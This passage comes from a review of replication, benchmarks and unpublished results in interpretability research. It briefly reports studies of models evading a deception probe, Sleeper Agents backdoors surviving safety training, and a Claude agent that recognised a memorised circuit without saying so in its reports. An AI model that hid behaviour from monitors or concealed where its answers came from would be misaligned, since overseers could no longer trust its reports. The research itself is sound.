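Their control questions show that a tendency to say yes explains some of the effect but not all of it. At one of the settings where Qwen3 did best, the injection also led it to say in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands. In 16%, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it detected real injections. At many other layers, Qwen3 was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

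The models were also poor at identifying the injected thought. When Qwen3 named a wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald then stopped the injection just before the model began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but when the injection was at later layers, the model mentioned the right concept much less often. They concluded that the model detects something unusual without identifying it, and that continuing the injection during the answer pushes the model towards the right word. Lindsey had already suggested an anomaly detector as one possible mechanism.

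#### Signals that the model does not voice

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used a more sensitive measure on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the opening exchange of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model about it. They measured the probability that the model would say yes, rather than whether it did.

With a plain question, the injection raised that probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. After the model read a document about how a language model could introspect, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The model could also pick several of the nine injected concepts from a list, though it never identified cats or bread.

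The document's effect did not generalise well. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured each prompt's accuracy by averaging the share of injections the model detected and the share of controls it correctly rejected, so guessing gives 50%. The document raised accuracy from 50% to 70% in the main model but lowered it from 75% to 38% in a larger Llama model. The main model's best result, 84%, came from a vague question after meaningless filler text. If the team had tried only one prompt, its conclusion would have depended heavily on which one it chose.

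Two blog posts question what such measurements mean. *Introspection or confusion?* suggests that, in small models, an injection may only make the model less sure of its answers. In the experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, injections hardly affected plain factual questions but shifted some commonly misunderstood ones by up to 26 percentage points, so confusion could explain part of the effect. *Introspection or entropy?* reports another open-model replication and accepts that some models sometimes notice an injection, but disputes that this is introspection. A student project at Harvard, *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), found that self-reports were narrow and sensitive to the prompt.

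#### Detection with no false positives

The strongest evidence from open models comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang and colleagues, which reports moderate detection with no false positives in Gemma 3 27B and the large Qwen3 model. These results held even when the prompt told the model to be cautious, or offered it another chance to talk about a concept of its choice. Without that chance, a steered model might claim to detect a thought just so it could mention the concept.

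According to the abstract, there were no false positives "across diverse prompts and dialogue formats", which is a broader claim than the results support. False positives rose when the prompt hinted at what an injection feels like, when it didn't mention injections, and when the model had to write the exchange as a story.

Macar and colleagues also tested where the ability comes from. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo, another open model, could tell the two cases apart only after its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. This counts against the idea that the ability is specific to Anthropic's post-training, although Claude may still be better at it. Lindsey is a co-author, so the study is not an independent replication, but other researchers can check it because the models and code are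 public.

The basic behaviour therefore exists outside Claude. The null result on Llama was probably mistaken, but it was still useful because the researcher published the code and settings, which let readers trace the disagreement to the choice of layers.

### Second Look Research

These replications came from people who happened to be interested. Second Look Research is an attempt to organise such work. It began in 2025, when Zephaniah Roe, then a student at the University of Chicago, complained on the forum LessWrong that several well-received AI safety papers were hard to replicate. Roe wrote that one popular paper was mostly false and looked good only because of a very specific evaluation. Roe estimated that a junior researcher could judge how solid a paper was in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could check most of the important safety papers for about $200,000 a year.

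Several readers offered money, including one who would probably give at least $100,000. Another reader called the post indistinguishable from noise because Roe had not named any of the papers. Roe replied that it would be unfair to name a paper without a full write-up, but admitted not having contacted its authors. Another reader, whose team had tried to build on a published paper, said the work took far longer than Roe's estimate. Roe explained that the estimate left out writing up the results and corresponding with the authors.

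Whether replication saves effort depends partly on how long it takes. If one check in ten exposes a problem that would otherwise mislead later researchers, a 25-hour check saves time on average when the problem would have wasted more than 250 hours of their work, or about six weeks for one person. For a 200-hour check, the threshold is 2,000 hours, or about a year. This leaves out the benefit of a successful replication, which lets other researchers build on a result with more confidence.

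Roe went on to set out the project's approach in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*. The team would write each experiment from scratch, following the paper, and then look for problems such as weak baselines or effects that appear in only one family of models. It would choose papers by five criteria:

- how much the paper shapes discussion, policy or practice at AI companies
- how much other research depends on it
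- how likely it seems to fail
- how much time and money a replication would take
- how recent it is, since a replication within weeks can still guide follow-up work

Roe rejected bounties as the main way to pay for this, because computing alone could cost thousands of dollars per paper.

The project ran a fellowship in summer 2026 at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, according to *Summer AI safety opportunities at UChicago XLab*. The fellows encountered incomplete code, settings that differed from those in the paper, and experiments with no public code. Writing up a result could take longer than the engineering. But once a replication works, the team expects to spend between $0 and $5,000 per paper to rerun it on a newly released model. It planned to try this in the autumn with one part-time undergraduate.

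#### A published replication

Much of Second Look's work concerns how models behave, but one of its published replications is about interpretability. Lindsey had also found that while Claude copies out a sentence, it represents an unrelated concept more strongly if the prompt tells it to think about that concept than if the prompt tells it not to. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports the same effect in 14 open-weight models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters.

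The fellows used different models and a stricter comparison. Lindsey had compared the strength of the concept with zero, whereas the fellows compared it with the strength of unrelated concepts, which can also score slightly above zero. The effect still appeared, and it showed no clear trend with model size. A model with under a billion parameters seems unlikely to monitor its own thoughts, so the fellows suspect a simpler mechanism, in which the instruction marks the sentence as something to pay attention to, but they did not test this directly.

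They did test the worrying possibility that a model might use this control to hide from a monitor. They told two Qwen3 models to get certain questions wrong and used a probe to check for deception. Neither model lowered the probe's score by more than noise, even when instructed to suppress whatever the probe was detecting.

### Objections to replication projects

A failed replication may be the replicator's own mistake. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* acknowledges this and commits the team to contacting the original authors, trying several fixes, and publishing what it tried if none works. A failed replication is stronger evidence against a finding when replicators make fewer mistakes. Suppose 80% of published findings are true and every false one fails to replicate. If replicators also fail to replicate 20% of the true findings, only 56% of failed replications involve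 false findings. If they fail to replicate 5% of the true findings, the figure rises to 83%.

Second Look's work shows how easily such mistakes happen. In Gemma 3, a few dimensions of the activity are so large that they obscure everything else. Until the fellows corrected for this, their Gemma results were very noisy, and a less careful team might have reported that the effect was absent. But if a result depends on a detail like this and the original paper leaves it out, a failed replication is partly due to that omission. Roe made a similar point about results that work only with unwritten know-how.

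Failed replications are harder to diagnose when the original models are closed. *Sleeper Agents* trained hidden bad behaviour into models and found that it could survive safety training. A contributor to the paper said that in many follow-up experiments the behaviour had not survived. The contributor did not fully understand why, and noted that the original models were closed.

Another objection is that influential papers are rarely outright false. Roe agrees, and expects most replications to find at most a couple of very minor issues. On this view, replication mainly shows how far a result extends and whether its explanation is right. The work on GPT-2's heads and on injected thoughts fits this view well.

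This makes the savings from early replication harder to demonstrate. When a reader asked for a safety paper whose early replication would have saved effort overall, Roe named a Redwood Research paper on adversarial training. But its own authors had already acknowledged that the original write-up was misleading, so it is a weak example of a problem that needed outside replicators.

Two readers also suggested that important findings may get checked anyway. One pointed out that AI companies have to test a safety technique before they adopt it, and the other that famous results attract critics. Roe replied that companies rarely publish these tests, and that other researchers may have built on a finding by the time it is famous.

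Independent researchers have tested some of the most prominent interpretability work. Several groups tested Lindsey's introspection result within months. Anthropic also invited outside comment on its claim that the Jacobian lens reveals a kind of working memory in language models. In the resulting collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. However, Nanda found that on some prompts, changing the model's intermediate step worked about as well as changing its final answer, whereas Anthropic had found that changing the intermediate step worked much better.

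Less famous papers have no such guarantee. A member of Miller's team, which retested the IOI circuit's faithfulness, said that reimplementing someone else's experiment exactly is slow and earns little reward. The team member did it mainly because the code was also useful for a software library. Roe's argument is strongest for papers that a few other teams rely on but aren't well known enough to attract a critic.

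### Why there is no replication rate

Nobody yet knows what share of interpretability findings replicate, because the published replications cover papers that someone found interesting, suspicious or easy to test. Second Look deliberately favours papers that seem likely to fail. Suppose that 20% of the field's papers look vulnerable and half of those replicate, while 90% of the rest do. The field's true replication rate is then 82%, but a project that takes 80% of its sample from the vulnerable papers would find a rate of 58%, even if it made no mistakes.

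Random sampling avoids this. Transparent Replications, a project in psychology, picks recent papers at random from top journals so that its results reflect the current state of the field. Interpretability researchers would first have to decide what to sample from, since much of their work appears in blog posts and preprints. They would also need a fairly large sample. If 35 of 50 randomly chosen papers replicated, the estimated replication rate would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

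They would also have to agree on what counts as success. In the social and behavioural sciences, one large project got replication rates from 29% to 75% depending on which of 13 criteria it applied. Lederman and Mahowald's study would count as a successful replication of the claim that models detect injections, but a much weaker one of the claim that they know what was injected. Similarly, Wiegman and colleagues confirmed where the competition in GPT-2 takes place but rejected the original account of the attention heads involved.

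Individual replications are still useful without a replication rate. *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* (Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues, 2026) argues that each one adds evidence about whether a finding is reliable and how strong the effect is. Someone who wants to use injected thoughts to monitor a model needs to know how often that model gives false alarms, and the average for the field wouldn't tell them.

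## Histories of benchmarks

Teams can compare methods without repeating each other's experiments if they all use the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, models and scoring rules. Benchmark churn happens when researchers replace evaluation tasks so quickly that results from different years cannot be compared. This wastes effort because nobody can tell whether a newer method is better than an older one or was only tested on easier tasks.

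### Measuring churn

One way to measure churn is to count the share of later papers on the same problem that reuse a benchmark, and the time until that share falls by half. Another is to check whether methods keep their order when researchers move to a new benchmark. Spearman's rank correlation measures this:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's ranks on the two benchmarks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

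Suppose, for illustration, that 40 papers propose methods for finding circuits in the year after a benchmark comes out, and 20 of them use it. Two years later there are 80 such papers, and again 20 use it. The share has fallen from 50% to 25%, so the benchmark's half-life is two years, even though the number of users hasn't changed. Now suppose five methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the old benchmark. If they rank 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on its replacement, the rank correlation ρ is 0.8 and most of the old conclusions hold. If they rank 4, 5, 3, 1, 2, ρ is −0.8 and the old results are a poor guide to the new ones.

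No one seems to have counted how often researchers reuse interpretability benchmarks. This section relies instead on which later papers adopted each benchmark, and on the few cases where researchers scored the same methods on more than one benchmark.

### Models with known circuits

Nobody knows the true circuits in an ordinary language model, so it is hard to check a method for finding them. *Tracr* (2023) avoided this problem with a compiler that turns readable code into the weights of a transformer, so the code provides a known correct explanation to check results against. The paper proposed the compiled models as test cases for interpretability tools, but acknowledged that they lack realism and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

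Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench* because they considered the compiled models too artificial. Most of those models' weights are zero, and the models never store several features in the same dimensions, as trained networks are thought to do. The team trained new transformers to run the same programs. They assigned each step of a program to a part of the network, swapped in that part's activity from another input, and penalised the network unless its output changed as the program's would under the same swap. They also swapped the activity of unassigned parts and penalised any change in the output, to keep the computation in the assigned parts. The collection has 86 models, including one for a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

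Earlier tests, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, showed little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a network it can remove. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better. But subnetwork probing relies on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their InterpBench models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect accuracy. ACDC's advantage may therefore partly reflect how they built the models.

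### Answers from outside the model

Other benchmarks use real language models and take the right answers from other sources. *RAVEL* (2024) uses known facts about things such as cities to test causal editing, which changes one fact in a model's output without changing others. It ran the first systematic test of this kind on five families of methods. The best was a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the relevant directions from labelled examples.

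*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took its correct answers for concept detection from a language model, which wrote texts containing a given concept for detectors to recognise. For steering, a language model judged whether each response was fluent, followed the instruction and included the concept. Earlier steering benchmarks had covered only a few methods at a small scale. On *AxBench*, simple baselines outperformed SAEs.

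Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench* so that SAEs would no longer be judged mainly by how well they reconstruct activity with few features. They scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including RAVEL. The Matryoshka design, which must also reconstruct the activity from small portions of its dictionary, did best on five of the eight, although it reconstructed activity slightly less well than some rivals. The ranking also depended on the language model. On one measure, Matryoshka had an advantage in Gemma 2 2B but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M.

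### The same methods on several tests

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) complained that researchers usually tested new methods with ad hoc evaluations. To set lasting standards, they fixed the tasks, models and altered prompts, and kept some test data private. The benchmark has one track for finding circuits and another for finding features that carry a particular variable.

Because the real models have no known circuits, MIB scores a method by how closely its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour at many sizes:

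distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's edges, and the best possible distance is 0. Mueller and colleagues also trained an InterpBench-style model with a known IOI circuit and measured how well each method separated the true edges from the others. On that score, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve on average. Some of their results on IOI were:

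| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Fast approximation, altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Fast approximation, average activity | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Refined approximation, altered prompts | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
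| Random circuit | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching ranked first on GPT-2 small but last on the known circuit, where it did worse than random scores. The team ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain the poor result. For the other nine methods with scores in all three columns, the rankings on the two real models, GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5, agree well (ρ = 0.89). The ranking on the known circuit agrees much less with those on GPT-2 small (0.35) and Qwen2.5 (0.58). Including exact patching lowers the correlation between the known circuit and GPT-2 small to −0.03. These correlations are rough because there are few methods and several have tied scores.

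The scoring rule may explain part of the gap. The fast approximation found the known circuit slightly better when it used average activity than when it used activity from altered prompts. On GPT-2 small it scored far worse with average activity, but MIB's distance score itself uses altered prompts, which favours methods that do the same. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a more general problem with faithfulness scores. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the conditions in which the circuit works, so the score can rank a circuit above another of the same size that reproduces the model's behaviour better. The paper showed this by editing known circuits, so a poor search algorithm can't be the cause.

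MIB's first contest attracted four teams with ten methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). In the circuit track, the best method depended on which of MIB's two scores was used. One entry's distance on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 small, tied for the best in the published table, but 0.57 in Qwen2.5, where only random circuits did worse. None of the entries has a published score on the known circuit, so the contest doesn't show whether they find true edges better than older methods.

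### Testing the benchmarks themselves

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls SAEBench the de facto standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and checks six of its measures, including one added after SAEBench was published. Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, the scores of two SAEs, each scored once, must differ by about 3.93s before the difference is reliable. This threshold was below 0.01 for the best measures. For one version of targeted probe perturbation, it was 0.083, while the average score was only 0.094.

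One measure of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) removes the features linked to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. At many settings, scores on this measure fell as the SAEs trained for longer. Another measure, spurious correlation removal, is based on Marks and colleagues' use of SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender. On artificial data with known features, a perfect SAE scored lower on this second measure than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends dropping both measures.

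The remaining measures often disagreed. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 for four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 for four variants of one design. On several measures, the best variant was different for each of three training seeds. Researchers usually compare small variants like these, so many published improvements to SAEs may be noise.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) considered SAEBench too noisy, so they created the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* by generating activity from 16,384 known features. Matryoshka SAEs again recovered features best despite poor reconstruction, so SAEBench's main conclusion carried over, although it had rested partly on the two measures that Chanin later rejected. This is encouraging but not independent evidence, since Chanin worked on both benchmarks and the audit. The artificial features are also directions that simply add together,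 which may not be true of everything a real model represents.

Even papers that reuse a benchmark may not produce comparable results. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used AxBench's scoring to argue that it had underestimated SAEs. They labelled SAE features using tagged posts from Stack Exchange, kept 50 of the most promising matches, and tuned the steering strength for each. The SAEs did almost as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but worse than prompting. However, the LoRA score came from the original AxBench paper, which used different concepts. The comparison with prompting is fairer because Jørgensen and Hansen tested both methods on the same concepts.

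### What survived

Later benchmarks have mostly incorporated earlier ones. Of InterpBench's 86 models, 85 come from compiled programs. RAVEL is now part of both SAEBench and MIB, and MIB also includes an InterpBench-style model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether an AI agent can explain what the parts of a circuit do. Earlier benchmarks with known circuits had tested only whether a method could find the parts.

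Researchers have also kept using familiar tasks. A new circuit task needs pairs of prompts that differ in just the right way, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) says circuit discovery has stayed largely confined to a standard set of tasks because these pairs are hard to construct. Using a standard set also makes results easier to compare.

### Published explanations as the answer key

In March 2026, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested what happens when researchers treat published explanations as the right answers. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 received the components of circuits from six earlier analyses and designed experiments to work out what each component did. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5, as judge, matched the resulting explanations to those in the original papers.

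The agent's answers agreed fairly well with the published ones, but so did the answers of a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and could not run more experiments. Scoring only the final answer gave the agent no credit for testing its ideas on new prompts.

Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When the team checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

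Memorisation also made agreement less informative. Like GPT-5, Claude could recall the IOI circuit without running any experiments. A reader of its reports could easily have missed that it recognised the task, because it never mentioned this during the analysis and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. It also guessed an algorithm close to the published one for a task about tracking which object is in which box.

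To see how much the systems relied on memory, the team mixed experimental results on IOI with shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed at moderate levels of noise but dropped sharply once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. Memory alone therefore can't explain the scores. The stable accuracy before that point could come from memory or from real patterns still visible through the noise.

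The proposed alternative needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The team swapped the weights that decide where a head attends, then separately those that decide what it writes, and averaged the two effects to get a distance between heads. They scored each grouping with the silhouette, which for a single head is

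silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to others in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean tighter groups.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. The published groups also scored higher than random ones on the other four tasks tested. Groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published groups, but the two were almost unrelated for IOI in Pythia-160M (rank correlation 0.03).

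The silhouette measure avoids the problem of memorised answers, but it tests only how components are grouped, not how they are described. A system that grouped the name movers correctly but described them as date detectors would get a perfect score. The evidence for the measure also comes partly from its agreement with human groupings, which it was meant to replace as the standard. The team calls the measure a proof of concept. Models trained to run known programs provide more reliable answers to check descriptions against, but they are less realistic.

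### Progress or churn

Short-lived benchmarks are common throughout machine learning. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that many benchmarks quickly stagnated or became saturated, meaning that top scores left little room for improvement. Many others were used in only a few studies. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found more saturation among older and more cited ones, and less among those with larger test sets. Keeping test data private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

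Interpretability researchers have mostly replaced benchmarks because they distrusted the answers or the scoring, but saturation is starting to appear as well. On arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, two of MIB's baseline methods already have a distance of 0.00. One of MIB's multiple-choice tasks has only 50 private test questions, too few to separate methods that perform nearly equally.

Replacing a flawed benchmark can be progress. Keeping the two failed SAEBench measures for continuity would preserve comparisons that mean little. Replacement also loses less continuity when the new benchmark includes the old one, as SAEBench includes RAVEL. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still finds no widely accepted standards for evaluation, and says that groups optimise their methods for different goals. A new benchmark adds to that problem if nobody connects its results to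 those from older benchmarks.

A replacement benchmark is progress if it corrects a demonstrated error in the old one and its makers rescore the leading older methods on it. The error should be a case where the right answer is known and the old benchmark gives a wrong one. If the ranking of methods changes, the makers should be able to trace the change to that error. A replacement that offers only new tasks and scores is churn, even if the tasks are more realistic.

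InterpBench passes only part of this test. It gave good reasons to distrust compiled models and rescored five existing methods, but the small gradients make it unclear why the ranking changed. Chanin's audit found the kind of error the test requires, because any replacement for spurious correlation removal should rank a perfect SAE first.

Rescoring older work usually takes little computing. SAEBench's designers aimed for one to two hours per SAE, and at that rate retesting 20 older SAEs would take 20 to 40 hours. MIB's contest required teams to upload their circuits or the importance scores behind them. If the problem that Geng and colleagues found leads to a new faithfulness score, researchers could apply it to those entries without rerunning the original methods.

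## Project records and unpublished results

Replications and benchmarks can test only work that someone has released. Nobody knows how much interpretability research is finished but never made available.

### Counting from the start

Medical researchers measure how often results go unpublished by following an inception cohort. They start with every study that an ethics committee approved, or that a register listed, in a given period. Years later, they search for publications from each study and ask the investigators about those with none. Because the list predates the results, a study's findings can't affect whether it is included.

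Follow-ups of this kind now cover about 165,000 clinical trials, 53% of which reached full publication. The median time from the end of a trial to publication was about two years. The odds of publication were 2.69 times as high for trials with positive results as for trials with negative or null results. If half of the negative or null trials were published, that ratio would mean that 73% of the positive ones were.

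Interpretability research needs no patients, so systematic reviews, which are also desk research, may be a closer comparison. *Following 411 Cochrane protocols to completion* found that only about 80% of the planned reviews had been published after more than eight years. The review teams had published their plans, so the share could be lower for desk research that nobody announces.

Much of the loss seems to happen before researchers submit their work to a journal. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study by Franco and colleagues of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. The experimenters had never written up roughly two-thirds of their null results.

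Interpretability experiments need no approval, so no list of them exists. It is also hard to say when a study begins, because a researcher can try an idea on a laptop and drop it the same day.

Even without a list of projects, researchers can count how often published papers report failure. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) did this in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* for research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and similar problems. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones. Such a count suggests that failures are missing but can't show how many, because researchers may also avoid ideas that look likely to fail, or present a failure as a success.

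Task choice also biases the published record on circuits. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers deliberately chose tasks that were simple to define and study, and that attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. The literature would therefore make circuit discovery look easier than it is even if every team published all its results.

### Lists that could stand in for a register

Some training programmes publish a list of their projects before the work starts. AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which teams work on a project for three months, included four projects under the heading "Mech-Interp" in its list for January to April 2025. It later published a list of outputs, so one can do a very small follow-up by comparing the two lists.

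All four teams reported something. One had submitted a paper on how language models process reasoning problems, which found that GPT-2 relies heavily on punctuation. Another gave preliminary results on transformers that handle numerical data. A third mostly described its work and said little about its findings.

The fourth team had planned to study bilinear models, a simplified design that may be easier to interpret, but instead reported on SAE errors and on whether a small language model plans ahead. One experiment on SAE errors was inconclusive, and the team got stuck while training a tool for another.

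Someone interested in bilinear models can't tell from the list of outputs whether the fourth team tried its original plan and failed or never began it, even though a simple count would give these projects a perfect score. The change of plan may have been sensible, and one sentence explaining it would have been enough.

The "Mech-Interp" heading also leaves out some relevant work. Another team at the same camp worked on AI control (ways to keep an untrusted model from doing harm) and spent its first six weeks testing whether linear probes could detect deception. It submitted the results to a workshop, then spent another two months steering models with deception features and comparing types of probe. The team's summary mentions these later experiments but doesn't give their results.

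Other project lists, such as the one from SPAR, would cover different people. Grant records could add independent researchers, although a grant may pay for a person's time rather than a defined study. Workshop abstracts are another option. *Full publication of results initially presented in abstracts* (Scherer, Meerpohl and colleagues, 2018) reviewed medical studies that checked whether abstracts were later published in full. But an abstract usually reports a result, so this method misses projects that failed before they had one.

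### What fellowships report

The output figures that fellowships publish cover AI safety research in general, and most are counts of people. Anthropic's fellowship, which funds and mentors researchers for several months, originally aimed for every fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. Anthropic later reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers.

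In a 2024 MATS survey of its alumni, 68% of the 72 respondents had published alignment research, but only 46% of alumni replied. The share among all alumni could therefore be from 31%, if none of the others had published, to 85%, if all of them had.

MATS's tracker of alumni publications is a better source because it doesn't depend on who answers a survey. According to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 146 of the 199 fellows in cohorts 5.0 to 7.1 (73%) had at least one publication. In a 2025 survey, the share among respondents from the same cohorts was 78%. MATS warns that successful alumni are more likely to answer the survey, but the bias looks small on this measure.

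The timing of the count makes a bigger difference, because counting too early can make work that will be published later look as if it never will be. Only 36% of respondents from the two cohort 8 groups reported a publication in the 2025 survey, but the later tracker found one for 59% of fellows in those groups. For cohort 9.0, whose fellows had had only about six months, the figure was 14%.

None of these figures measures how many results go unpublished. A fellow who tries five ideas and publishes one counts as a success, even if the other four produced results that nobody else will see. MATS also says that its participants have coauthored more than 200 papers, but readers can't tell how many projects went unpublished without knowing how many were started.

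An unpublished project is not necessarily waste. AI Safety Camp calls itself primarily a training programme, and a beginner can learn a lot from a project that produces no new results.

### A proposed follow-up

No one appears to have run an inception-cohort study of interpretability. The following design is a proposal that adapts the medical method.

The researchers would first save dated copies of several project lists. The 2026 AI Safety Camp ended in April, so its projects would be a good place to start. Two readers who don't know the outcomes would pick out the interpretability projects from their descriptions, regardless of heading, and record the question each project was meant to answer.

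One and two years after the projects ended, the researchers would search for results in papers, forum posts, personal blogs and code repositories. They would then write to the leader of every project without a public result to ask whether the project had started, what answer it had reached, if any, and why no result was public. They would also check whether published projects had answered their original questions.

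The important rate is

share lost = finished projects with no public result / all finished projects

Suppose a list has 100 projects and the search finds results for 45. The leaders of the other 55 projects are asked what happened, and 40 reply. Ten say that the project never started, 18 that they gave up before learning anything, and 12 that they finished but released nothing. If none of the 15 leaders who did not reply finished, the share of finished projects with unreleased results is 12/57, or 21%. If all 15 finished, it is 27/72, or 38%. Counting every project without a public result as lost would have given 55%.

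The researchers should report abandoned projects separately, because a team that stops after two weeks may still have learned why an idea doesn't work. They should also compare how often positive and negative results go unpublished. If negative results go unpublished more often, the published literature is biased as well as incomplete.

This design would mostly cover newcomers and their mentors, which is its main weakness. Established academics and company teams may publish a different share of what they finish, and they don't usually announce projects in advance.

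### Failed projects that researchers wrote up

Some researchers publish their failures voluntarily. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025), by the blogger BorisTheBrave, describes three interpretability projects from a sabbatical.

In the first project, the blogger investigated whether language models multiply numbers with a method similar to one that other researchers had found for addition. The blogger found a direction in the model's activity that tracked the logarithm of a number, but removing it had no significant effect. In the third project, the blogger tested a new kind of SAE that is much easier to train. A small change cut its reconstruction error by 10%, but the features did not seem good enough to justify more work.

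The second project, on how small networks memorise random facts, shows how researchers learn of earlier failures. Neel Nanda had told the blogger directly that the problem was "cursed", and Google DeepMind had already spent considerable effort on it. The blogger tried anyway and concluded that the networks exploit coincidences in the random facts, which leaves little to interpret. The blogger also found that the networks could store about two bits per parameter, and later discovered that this was a standard result. The earlier work had been published, but the blogger repeated it because they hadn't known to look for it.

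A commenter objected that these were hardly failures, since each had a write-up and code, "which is further than most failed projects get". The commenter wanted to hear about projects that had failed at an earlier stage and about obvious blunders, because newcomers tend to repeat the same mistakes. The commenter also found that one of the linked code repositories was private.

After such complaints, the blogger called the next instalment *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)*. In one project, the blogger tried to make a model pay more attention to chosen instructions by steering their tokens towards upper case. Early results looked promising, but on a more advanced model any steering made the text less noticeable. The post leaves out the blogger's main project of that period, done with Redwood Research, because Redwood has a high bar for publication. A high bar keeps weak work out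 of circulation, but it can also delay useful partial results or keep them unpublished.

These lists prove that unpublished failures exist and that some are informative. They can't show how common such failures are, because researchers who share their failures are unlikely to be typical.

### Easy to share, hard to find

Interpretability researchers can share a negative result much more easily than a clinical team can, because a forum post needs no journal and readers accept it as a normal form of publication. In the 2024 MATS survey, LessWrong posts were the most common type of publication. Google DeepMind released its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in a blog post.

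*Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) also mentions formal outlets for negative results, including a journal that has seen little activity in recent years and "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", a workshop for unexpected negative results at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. If most researchers never write up their null results, as Franco and colleagues found, adding more journals will not help much.

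Informal sharing leaves results scattered. Lan and colleagues describe replications, criticisms and negative results spread across blog posts, Twitter threads, Discord servers and private messages. A reply on Discord is hard to find later, and the server can disappear. Researchers also get little credit for these contributions, which is one reason Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform for them. To survey the wider field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) had to cover every alignment paper on the main preprint server, all posts on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, and that search would still miss private messages.

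Titles can also make results hard to find. Someone planning to steer a model with upper-case tokens would have little reason to open a post about "minor" projects, and would find it hard to cite one paragraph of it as evidence.

A write-up of a failed experiment saves other teams effort only if they find it before repeating the experiment. Suppose the write-up takes 10 hours to produce and would save each team that reads it 80 hours. If each team about to repeat the experiment has a 10% chance of finding it, the expected saving is 8 hours per team, so at least two such teams are needed for the total expected saving to exceed the time spent writing. At a 50% chance, the expected saving is 40 hours per team, so one team is enough.

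Lee argues that leaving failures unpublished made sense when finding a relevant one took more work than trying the idea again, but that language models have changed this because they can search a huge number of reports quickly. Lee has not tested this argument. A model can't find failures that were described only in private conversations or deleted threads.

Not every failure is worth reporting, even if searching is easier. Lee warns that many careless reports could be worse than none, and distinguishes sound experiments that found nothing from experiments with flawed methods. Flawed experiments are worth reporting only if others are likely to make the same mistake. In interpretability the two can be hard to tell apart, since a steering experiment may fail because the idea is wrong or because the code has a bug. A useful report would at least include the code, the settings and a case in which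 the same code works.

### Research that companies hold back

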